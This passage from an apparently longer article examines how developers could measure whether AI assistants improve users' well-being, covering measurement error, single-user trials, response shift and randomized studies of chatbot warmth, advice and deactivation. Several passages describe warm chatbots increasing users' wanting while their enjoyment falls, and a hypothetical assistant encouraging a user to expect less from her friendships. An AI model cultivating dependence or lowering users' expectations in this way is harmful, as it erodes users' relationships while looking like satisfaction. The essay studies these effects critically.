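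If Ruth answered only 20 prompts a week, the threshold would be about 1.3 points, and her fall from 6.0 to 5.4 would be too small to detect by comparing one week with another. To lower the threshold to 0.6, she would need about 90 answers in each period, or about four and a half weeks' worth. Even then, a true fall of 0.6 would cross the threshold only half the time.

A single rating may be about half error, but averaging many ratings removes much of that error, so a developer can often gain more by adding prompts than by adding questions to each prompt. To estimate a question's error, the developer can occasionally repeat it within the same form, as *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* recommends. Ruth's mood won't have changed much in half a minute, so most of the difference between her two answers will be error.

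### Stable measures and sensitive measures

Several studies have compared questions about life as a whole with reconstructions of the previous day. In two studies, Hudson, Anusic and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, found that answers to the questions about life as a whole were more stable across a month than the reconstructions. Those answers also agreed at least as well as the reconstructions did with reports from people who knew the participants. Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan (2022), in *A direct comparison of the temporal stability and criterion validities*, measured people up to three times over a month. Most of the variation in every measure was stable, with life satisfaction the most stable and negative feelings from the reconstructions the least.

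These results are good evidence that overall questions can measure someone's usual level of well-being, but weaker evidence that they can detect change. A measure can be stable because it contains little error, because it responds slowly, or both. Day reconstructions can also differ because the days themselves differed, which they are meant to detect.

Krueger and Schkade's own study shows how hard these explanations are to separate. They had 229 employed women in Texas reconstruct two Wednesdays, two weeks apart, and answer some overall questions. These are the correlations between the two occasions:

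| Measure | Correlation over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with home life | 0.74 |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.68 |
| Net feeling over the day | 0.64 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.59 |
| Share of time in a mainly unpleasant state | 0.50 |

Here life satisfaction was slightly less stable than net feeling, possibly because the researchers measured it with a single question that had only four answers. Few people's lives change much in two weeks, so most of the change in life satisfaction scores was probably measurement error, but the women's feelings could really have differed between the two Wednesdays. The share of unpleasant time was the least stable, perhaps because a small change in one rating can switch a whole episode from pleasant to unpleasant.

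If a single 0-to-10 life-satisfaction question had the same reliability of 0.59, and the standard deviation of 1.52 from the Australian survey, the smallest reliable change would be about 2.7 points. Ruth's life satisfaction could therefore have risen or fallen substantially even though she answered 7 both times.

*Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* measured how reliably momentary reports detect changes in rumination, the habit of dwelling on distress. The reports distinguished people's usual levels very well, with a reliability of 0.94, but the reliability of changes was only 0.67. Excluding participants who had answered fewer than 40 prompts raised it to 0.76. Changes on questionnaires that asked people to look back had reliabilities of 0.71 among adolescents and 0.84 among college students, so momentary reports don't necessarily detect change better. But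 the questionnaires might partly have measured changes in how participants saw themselves, and the findings on rumination may not apply to well-being.

### A trial with one participant

A reliable change in Ruth's feelings could still have a cause other than the assistant, such as the approaching exam. A trial on a single person can help separate the assistant's effect from other causes by randomly changing what the assistant does from week to week.

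Suppose the developer wants to know whether Ruth feels better when the assistant ends evening chats after half an hour. Ruth agrees to an eight-week trial, divided into four pairs of weeks. In each pair, a coin toss decides which week has short chats and which has chats of any length. The coin matters because Ruth might otherwise choose short chats in weeks when she already had plans with friends. Her average feelings might look like this:

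| Pair of weeks | Short chats | Unlimited chats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | +0.8 |

The average difference is 0.35 points in favor of short chats. If chat length made no difference, each week's average would have been the same however the coin landed, and different tosses would have changed only the signs in the last column. Four coin tosses can produce 16 patterns of signs. Two of them give an average of at least 0.35, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable one time in eight. The smallest possible value for this probability is 1 in 16 with four pairs and 1 in 64 with six.

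More prompts each week won't make up for too few weeks. Suppose Ruth's true weekly average varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Even with unlimited prompts, a simple comparison of four weeks of each kind could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 or more. Ten weeks of each would lower that to about 0.44. Comparing neighboring weeks helps if her mood drifts slowly, as it might when an exam approaches.

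This design works only when the effects of one week mostly fade by the next, so it can't test the study help. The developer can leave out the first day or two of each week to let the previous week's effects fade, but that isn't long enough when the effect is a friendship weakening over months. A trial could therefore correctly find that longer chats improve Ruth's well-being within a week, but miss that they harm it over a year.

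Ruth will also notice how long the chats are, and may rate a week of short chats higher because she expects them to be good for her. For a subtler change, such as how often the assistant praises her, she could consent to the trial in advance without knowing which week is which. But the praise could still raise her ratings just by changing her idea of a good week.

### Learning from other users

Eight weeks is a long time for an uncertain answer about one setting. If other users have done the same trial, the developer can combine Ruth's result with theirs:

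pooled effect = w × Ruth's effect + (1 − w) × average effect for other users

The weight w is the variance of the true effects between users, divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of Ruth's own result. Her four differences give a standard error of about 0.21. If short chats raise other users' feelings by 0.1 on average, and the true effects vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.2, then w is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.044), or about 0.48. Ruth's pooled effect is then 0.48 × 0.35 + 0.52 × 0.1, or about 0.22. As she completes more weeks, her standard error will shrink and her own results will get more weight.

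Chalmers and Campbell tested a related method for questionnaires answered before and after a treatment. The method uses the whole group's average change to adjust each person's estimated change. In their simulations, this slightly biased the estimates for people who hadn't changed, but it generally controlled false alarms better and detected real changes more often.

Pooling works badly for unusual users. Suppose short chats lowered another user's average feeling by 0.3 in her own trial, with the same standard error. Her pooled effect would be about −0.09, which a developer might easily dismiss. Such users may well exist, since Lundh's examples included people whose fear and avoidance moved in opposite directions. The developer should keep each user's own result next to the pooled one, and compare Ruth with people in similar circumstances, such as other students who live alone, instead of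 with all users.

### Ranking the five signals

For changes over a few weeks, the evidence supports a tentative ranking of three of the five signals:

| Rank | Signal | Ability to detect change in one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feelings in the moment | Two weekly averages must differ by about 1 point out of 10, or less with more prompts |
| 2 | Flourishing profile | Scores for the parts of life the assistant affects can move much more than an overall score |
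| 3 | Life satisfaction | Must change by about 6 points out of 30 on the five-statement scale, or perhaps 3 out of 10 on a single question |
| Unranked | Remembered experience | Little direct evidence |
| Unranked | Stated regret or endorsement | Little direct evidence |

The first-place ranking of momentary feelings is the most secure, because a developer can reduce the noise by collecting more reports. The flourishing profile ranks second mainly by inference from two points. The women in Texas gave steadier answers about home and work than about life as a whole, and an assistant that helps with studying should affect accomplishment more than overall satisfaction. But each part of a short profile rests on only two or three answers, and Butler and Kern didn't test whether their scores respond to change. The order could also reverse for some events. If Ruth passes her exam, she may be more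 satisfied with her life for years, while her daily mood soon returns to normal.

Remembered experience might rank fairly high, since retrospective questionnaires reliably detected changes in rumination. But people give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they look back on it, so Ruth could easily miss a change from two bad afternoons a week to four when she recalls a month.

Regret is hard to rank because each answer concerns a different choice, so there is usually no earlier score to compare it with. A developer could track how often Ruth regrets her chats each month, and would probably notice a sharp rise. Improvements are harder to detect because her regret score for the study help is already close to zero.

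## When the answers change because the person's standards have changed

Suppose Ruth's life satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 as she loses touch with her friends, and a year later it is back at 7, although she still hardly sees them. Leaving random error aside, there are three possible reasons. She may really feel as good as she used to, perhaps because she has found other things to enjoy. She may feel worse, but now call a 7 what she once called a 6. Or she may care less about friendship, so that losing it no longer counts for much when she judges her life. More than one of these can be true, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

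### Response shift

People with life-threatening diseases often report a stable or even improving quality of life. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) proposes that patients adapt to illness partly through response shift, a change in their standards, their values or their idea of what quality of life is.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of three kinds of response shift. In recalibration, a man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine, then rates the same pain 3 after a kidney stone shows him what severe pain is like. In reprioritization, someone left with a permanent disability after a car crash comes to value relationships more than physical abilities. In reconceptualization, the concept changes, as when someone who has been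 through depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Standards can also rise. The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews they described the training as helpful. They had probably become better at noticing their own dogmatism. An assistant that taught Ruth to write well might lower her opinion of her essays.

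Vanier and colleagues prefer a stricter definition, in which response shift occurs whenever a change in the answers isn't fully explained by a change in the thing the researchers want to measure. Whether new priorities distort a score therefore depends on what that thing is. If Ruth's score rises after she stops caring about friendship, the higher score is correct if the developer wants to know how well her life is going by her present values, but misleading if the developer wants to know how well it is going by the values she had when she started using the assistant.

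### The then-test

The most common way to detect recalibration is the then-test, in which people answer about the present and then re-rate their past by their present standards. In an example from *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient named Bill rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after. Looking back, he thought the 8 should have been a 6. His ratings fell by 3 points, but by his present standard his pain improved by only 1. The other 2 points came from recalibration.

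This calculation assumes that Bill used the same standard for both later ratings and remembered his earlier pain accurately. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) tested both assumptions in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*. They had 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering seven questions before and after radiotherapy, typically about six weeks apart, and then while rating the first occasion again.

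Neither assumption held up. The patients changed their standard of comparison 70 times between the first interview and the second, but 83 times between the second interview and the then-test, which followed immediately. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 because she compared it with her life before cancer, then rated the week before treatment 7 because she compared it with how she felt now. Recall was also unreliable, as patients considered the same period and described it in the same way as they had the first time in only 60 of 162 answers.

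People also reconstruct the past from their beliefs about how they have changed. If Ruth assumes that a month of study help improved her, she may remember starting out worse than she did, and the then-test will show progress that never happened. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, states that there is no valid way to separate recalibration from faulty recall. The study ignored differences of less than 10 points out of 100, which removes some of the noise but not a consistent bias.

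### Normal moods and shortened lives

Studies of chronic illness show how much measures of well-being can differ. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 kidney patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. For a week, a handheld computer prompted everyone to report their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

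| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Life satisfaction, from −3 to 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Predicted mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Predicted mood if never ill | 1.16 | Not asked |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. Healthy people greatly overestimated how miserable dialysis would make them, and patients seem to have overestimated how happy they would be without it.

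The study could reliably detect a mood difference only of 0.23 points or more, nearly half the standard deviation between people, so it doesn't prove that patients feel as good as healthy people. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, add that other people's wrong predictions are poor evidence of adaptation, and that researchers should ideally follow the same people from before the illness. Recalibration can also affect momentary ratings, since a patient may call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubted that this had happened but couldn't rule it out.

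Patients' choices suggest a much larger loss. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a survey that asked colostomy patients to imagine they had ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, even though the patients' moods were near normal. In another study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

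Kahneman (2008) argued that when healthy people make these trades, their answers measure fear. That can't be the whole explanation for patients, who already know what the condition is like. Patients might trade so much because they overestimate how happy good health would make them, but Loewenstein and Ubel report an experiment that counts against this. Participants thought about how their feelings about past events had faded. In an earlier study, this exercise had made people more optimistic about life with a disability, but here it had no significant effect on how many years they would give up to avoid one. People seem to want health partly for what it lets them do, whatever their mood. But these participants were only imagining the disability, so the experiment is weaker evidence about patients.

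Former colostomy patients can't settle whether current patients' standards have changed, because they remember living with a colostomy as far worse than current patients report. *Misremembering colostomies* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) found that former patients would also give up more of their lives to avoid one than current patients would, and about as much as the general public would. Former patients may have been relying on a theory of how bad it must have been, but current patients may equally have forgotten what they were missing.

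Expectations can also affect the standards people use to judge their lives. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after surgery that gave them either a permanent or a reversible opening in the abdomen. The permanent patients' average score on the Cantril ladder rose from 5.57 to 6.89, while the average for patients who could hope for a reversal fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Those hoping for a reversal may have kept comparing their lives with the ones they expected to get back. Only 33 people gave usable answers at both the start and the end, and the researchers didn't sample moods, so we can't tell whether the permanent patients felt better or just judged their lives more leniently.

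### Adaptation to other life events

In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, an idea known as the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain that classical theories of this kind rule out lasting changes in well-being, because everyone returns to a baseline that depends mainly on heredity.

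Diener and colleagues found that this is only partly true. They relied mostly on a German survey that interviewed the same people every year. On average, marriage raised life satisfaction only briefly. Widowed people took about eight years to recover, and not quite fully. Divorce and unemployment also had lasting effects. People whom officials certified as completely disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction, with very little recovery over about seven years. Given the spread of answers in the Australian survey, that would be about 1.8 points out of 10.

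Averages also hide large differences between people. Some Germans remained more satisfied for years after they married and others remained less satisfied, so the average changed little. Over 17 years, 24 percent of respondents moved significantly away from their original level of satisfaction.

Later findings conflict on some events. Andrew Clark and Yannis Georgellis (2013) used 18 years of British data and found that people adapted quickly and completely to divorce and widowhood, but not to unemployment. In 2012, Maike Luhmann and three co-workers combined 188 publications and found that most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than they affected feelings.

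If widows' life satisfaction recovers, they may feel better or they may expect less. A lasting fall is harder to attribute to changed standards. If people lower their standards after a loss, their scores will understate the damage, so the real effect of disability may be larger than the measured 1.2 standard deviations.

### Correcting for a changed scale

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, and 87 percent of them found some response shift. Typical recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. These are mostly group averages, in which people who raise their standards cancel out people who lower them, so the shift in one person could be much larger.

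Anchoring vignettes are one way to look for it. A vignette is a short description of an imaginary person's life, which the user rates on the same scale as her own. The description never changes, so a new rating suggests that the user has changed. Suppose Ruth rates two vignettes when she starts using the assistant and again a year later:

| Life | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| A lonely woman in a dull job | 3 | 5 |
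| A woman with close friends and work she loves | 9 | 9 |
| Ruth's own | 7 | 7 |

She now rates the two vignettes 5 and 9, and her own satisfaction 7, which is halfway between them. She originally rated the vignettes 3 and 9, and halfway between those ratings is 6. If her scale has changed evenly between these points, her 7 now means what a 6 used to mean, and her satisfaction has fallen by a point. Subtracting a point from all her ratings would be wrong, because a 5 now corresponds to an old 3 and a 9 is still a 9.

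If all six ratings contain equal and independent random errors, the corrected change has about 1.6 times as much error as the uncorrected one. The correction also assumes that Ruth judges imaginary lives the same way she judges her own.

Vignettes don't easily distinguish a change in how someone uses the scale from a change in values, either. Ruth might rate the lonely woman higher because she no longer thinks loneliness is so bad. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) classifies vignettes as a test for changed priorities. A developer could add a vignette about a different misfortune, such as chronic pain. Ruth has probably changed how she uses the scale if she rates both lives higher than before, and has probably changed her mind about friendship if only the lonely woman's rating rises.

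Calibration questions apply the same idea to many familiar things. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, first rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale much as the others did. They also ranked their own illness as less serious relative to the other circumstances, which stretching the scale can't explain because it doesn't change the order. This is good evidence that the patients' higher ratings weren't just recalibration.

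Other corrections, such as the then-test, rely on memory, and *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* adjusted the then-test for recall bias in older hospital patients. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a version of the Cantril ladder in which people write down the best and worst lives they can imagine. Later, they write new descriptions and mark where the old ones belong on the new ladder. Ruth wouldn't need to remember how she felt, since she would have her earlier descriptions in front of her.

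When a user's priorities change, the developer can score the same answers with both the old and new weights. When Ruth named five areas of her life, she gave friends a weight of 30 percent and studies 25 percent, and her score was 64.5 in both months. If her weights change to 15 percent for friends and 40 percent for studies, her score rises from 61.5 to 69 over the same two months. She is then clearly better off by her new values but not by her old ones, and no correction can determine which values should count.

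### Benefit, error or harm

Lowering one's standards can be a benefit. A patient who will never recover gains nothing by measuring every day against perfect health, and therapists often try to help people let go of such comparisons. Anyone who takes this view can accept a user's present answers as they are, which supports using life satisfaction as a proxy. If the user really does feel better, the view also supports measuring feelings in the moment. A hedonist would count the lower standards as a benefit only in that case.

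Someone who regards a changed standard as a measurement error wants to know how the score would have changed if the standard had stayed the same. Reports of feelings in the moment suit this purpose better because they require less comparison with other possible lives. So do concrete questions in a flourishing profile, such as how often Ruth saw a friend last month. Remembered experience lets her judge two months at one sitting by one standard, but it has all the memory problems of the then-test.

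The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that lowered standards can be part of the harm, because people unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have. These are called adaptive preferences. Sen cites a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although the widows were probably no healthier. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government program told them they deserved better. Both conclude that we should ask what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities.

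Their view favors a flourishing profile, because it still measures friendship and health when a user has stopped hoping for them. It gives little weight to satisfaction or later endorsement, since both rely on standards that deprivation has lowered. One objection is that outsiders are bad at judging other people's lives. The healthy people in the dialysis study predicted misery for patients whose average mood was pleasant, and they might have mistaken real contentment for resignation.

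The colostomy patients fit neither description neatly. Their moods had adapted, but they would still have given up 18 months of life for normal bowels. Of the five signals, stated regret or endorsement comes closest to capturing this, because a person can say whether she would undo a loss that no longer makes her sad. It fails for people like Sen's widows if they have stopped wanting what they lack.

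It also matters whether the person can still recover what she lost. Continuing to long for a normal body probably does little good for someone with a permanent colostomy. But Ruth could get her friends back by calling them, and missing them is one of the main reasons she might call. If she stops missing them, perhaps because an assistant has encouraged her to expect less, her scores may recover while her chance of seeing them again shrinks.

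## Do users who like an AI's answers end up better off?

Whether users like an assistant is the easiest thing for a developer to learn. If users who liked an assistant reliably ended up better off, most other measures would be unnecessary. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers liked a misleading chatbot about as much as a better one until they learned what they had bought, but they were judging a single imaginary purchase. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 followed people's lives for weeks or months. In most of them, how much people liked an assistant was a poor predictor of their later well-being, though the effects on well-being were small in either direction.

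Comparing users can mislead, because a cheerful person may rate both her assistant and her life highly even if the assistant does nothing for her. Developers mainly need to know whether the version people like more also leaves them better off. To find out, they have to assign people to versions at random.

### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Everyone answered ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being before the conversation, straight after, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined these answers into one well-being score, measured roughly in standard deviations.

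At the follow-up, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They followed it more than 60 percent of the time even when the stakes were high. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved by 0.11 more. A developer who saw only these results would conclude that the advice worked.

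The hobby group's results cast doubt on that conclusion. Its members also got suggestions from the chatbot, and 59.5 percent followed them. Those who did had improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, a gap at least as large as the one in the advice group. People who follow suggestions may already be more motivated to change their lives, or more eager to tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

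Comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them avoids this problem. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so advice probably had little or no advantage over small talk. About 6 to 8 percent of people in each group got noticeably more depressed or anxious.

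The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Everyone in it talked to an AI, so we can't tell how they would have done if they had asked a friend or nobody. One conversation is also a very small part of a month, and even excellent career advice might take a year to help.

People's ratings were more informative about personalization. Some participants got a version of the chatbot that could see their questionnaire answers and personal details. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 percent against 73.6 percent), and those who followed it found it somewhat more helpful. The personalized group's well-being at follow-up was also 0.05 higher than the other group's. So a developer who compared the two versions by asking users weeks later would have picked the better one. But even the personalized advice did no more for well-being than talking about hobbies.

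### Warmth, liking and wanting

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one open model by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a relationship with the user.

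Each participant got one version at random. The table compares people who got one of the two warmer versions with those who got one of the two colder ones. The ratings run from 0 to 100, and the health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection.

| Measure | When measured | Effect of a warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
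| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | No significant effect |
| Pleasantness of mood | Before and after each conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | Start and end of the month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | Start and end of the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
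| Social health | Start and end of the month | No significant effect |

A developer would have made the chatbot warmer if they had measured how much people liked it or how they felt just after using it, but would have had no reason to if they had measured only helpfulness or mental health. The estimate for emotional health is fairly precise (interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial probably didn't miss a substantial benefit.

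Early ratings were especially misleading. In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to about 4. They had grown a little tired of the warm chatbots and had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Even then, people liked the moderately warm version best.

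Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. In this trial, participants became sadder at the end of conversations over the month, while the warmer versions became less appealing. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

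The researchers also looked for this pattern in individuals. They sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down, and 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure means little on its own, since random variation in the ratings would put some people in every category, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warmer version instead of discussing politics with a colder one, about one more did.

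Ruth, too, could open her evening chat every night while enjoying it less each week, so frequent use is an even weaker sign of benefit. Her momentary ratings during the chats could reveal the decline if she kept giving them for long enough.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to discuss British politics. The emotional group initially found the chatbot more likeable and more engaging. Over the whole month, they still liked it slightly more than the politics group did, by 2.1 points, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. In this comparison, helpfulness, unlike likeability, differed in the same direction as emotional health. One comparison is too little evidence to justify relying on helpfulness, but developers could at least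 ask about helpfulness and likeability separately instead of using one thumbs-up for both.

It is less clear whether the emotional conversations did any harm. The team also had a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, people who discussed politics for a month gained about 0.09 standard deviations in emotional health, while people who discussed their feelings neither gained nor lost. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but lacked the benefit of the political ones. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the daily and one-conversation groups. The size of the gain is also doubtful, because the estimate is almost at the bottom of its published interval, 0.08 to 0.25, when it would normally be near the middle.

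### Two weeks without an assistant

People who use an AI assistant every day presumably think it is worth their time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such people stop. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 percent of whom used it mostly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

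The table shows how the fourteen-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations. A negative figure means the fourteen-day group scored lower, so the negative figures for loneliness are improvements.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
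| Emotional state | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| General psychological well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Feeling competent | No significant effect | +0.18 |
| Feeling in control of one's life | No significant effect | +0.18 |

A developer who tracked only return visits would have counted these people as satisfied before the trial, and one who measured only emotional state would have concluded that assistants make no difference. The negative change in relationships showed up in questions about loneliness and friends but not in the more general scores, which is a good argument for using a flourishing profile.

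The likely explanation is that some people who couldn't ask ChatGPT asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead, which gave them more company. In their written answers, 7.7 percent explicitly described asking people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversations. The extra company didn't seem to reduce the time they spent working, as the two groups worked about the same number of hours.

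The effect on loneliness is small, about a twelfth of the smallest reliable change in one person's score on the Satisfaction With Life Scale. If Ruth tried the same experiment on herself, she might not detect any change, even if it reduced her loneliness as much as the average participant's.

The exact figure is also open to doubt. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86 percent of the fourteen-day group finished the trial, against 74 percent of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out were unusually lonely or content, the comparison could be biased, though the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for dropout. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded the people who valued it most. Somebody who relies on an assistant to cope with a disability, for example, might be far worse off without it.

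The improvement in loneliness two weeks after the trial might mean that people had rebuilt habits of talking to one another. But the fourteen-day group also said they were still using AI less, although their ChatGPT records didn't show a significant difference from the other group. Zhao and colleagues found a larger reduction in loneliness among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, but found no relationship with daily minutes of use. So a limit on daily minutes might not reduce loneliness.

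### Satisfied users in transcripts and surveys

Observational studies can follow people who use AI as they normally would, but they can't establish cause and effect. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, directly examines the link between liking and well-being, using 36,027 messages from 52 people who used the companion app Replika for three weeks as part of a randomized trial by Guingrich and Graziano. It compares what users and the chatbot wrote with how much users liked the experience and how their well-being changed.

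Liking the chatbot and doing better were uncorrelated. Users who liked it more tended to treat it as someone close to them, but they also expressed more distress and criticized themselves more. Falling self-esteem, poorer social health and changes in loneliness were associated with a largely different set of signs of distress. Someone having a terrible week may be especially grateful for a sympathetic reply, so her gratitude may partly reflect how bad her week was. A developer who treats that gratitude as a sign of success may wrongly conclude that the users in most need are the ones the chatbot serves best.

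With only 52 users, however, the thesis had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.4 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a modest link between liking and well-being. The original trial was randomized, but it didn't randomize how much users liked Replika, so the thesis can't show how making Replika more likeable would affect users' well-being.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers far more people over a longer period. The company surveyed 2,192 users of its assistant Claude in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about four aspects of well-being: life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, only the capability score changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people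 aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times as much.

Other answers were much more favorable. About 80 percent of the people interviewed had a positive attitude to AI. Of the 535 who discussed their skills at length, 80 percent named at least one that they had gained or improved, and 15 percent named one that had got worse. A developer who asked only what people had learned would have been very pleased, one who tracked life satisfaction would have seen no change, and one who tracked capability might have been worried.

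These answers can all be honest. Of the skills people described as new, 69 percent depended on AI, compared with 39 percent of improvements to skills they already had. Someone who can now build an app with Claude has gained something useful, but may still feel that she is learning more slowly than before. Within the capability score, agreement that one is steadily gaining knowledge and skills fell the most.

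The capability score also seems to miss some losses. People who said a skill had faded, or that they had handed it over to AI, didn't rate themselves significantly less capable overall. Anthropic suggests they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, the meaning of "capable" has changed for them, which is a form of response shift. Ruth could feel just as capable as before and still be unable to solve a problem in the exam room, where she can't ask for help. She would learn more from doing a practice paper without the assistant than from answering the survey question.

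This evidence doesn't show that Claude caused the fall in capability. There was no comparison group of people who didn't use it, and changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the decline. September is also when many young people start a new course or job, which could make anyone feel less capable. The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence that AI use can have this effect, because people who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent afterwards. But this difference appeared only at the later follow-up, and some of it may be pride in having managed without an assistant.

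Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four scores. The scores were more closely related to whether people felt that they used AI deliberately and could control how much they used it. This feeling had a correlation of 0.36 with knowing one's own mind, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. The correlations with capability and life satisfaction weakened once Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate everything highly. The other two were less affected, but the influence could run in the other direction, since people with close friends may have less reason to open an assistant out of habit.

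Some of the survey's results support listening to what users think of AI. People who felt it extended their abilities had slightly higher well-being, and people who used it reluctantly because they saw no alternative had lower well-being. The youngest users were also the least positive about AI, and their capability scores fell the most. Dissatisfaction may therefore be a useful warning sign, even where satisfaction is poor evidence that users are benefiting.

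Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, points out two further weaknesses. Only 28 percent of the original participants answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. The company also has an obvious interest in the answer. Surveys by others don't settle the question either. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to have moderate depression, but depression may lead people to use AI more.

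### Evidence that AI helps

The clearest benefits in these trials are brief. Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o about hobbies improved people's well-being, and they cite earlier studies in which conversations with AI gave a similar lift. By the follow-up in their own trial, scores had returned roughly to where they started. In the month-long trial, the warmer chatbots' effect on mood also shrank from one session to the next. A hedonist should still count these benefits, but a 2.5-point lift that lasts ten minutes is worth very little if the conversation replaces an hour with a friend.

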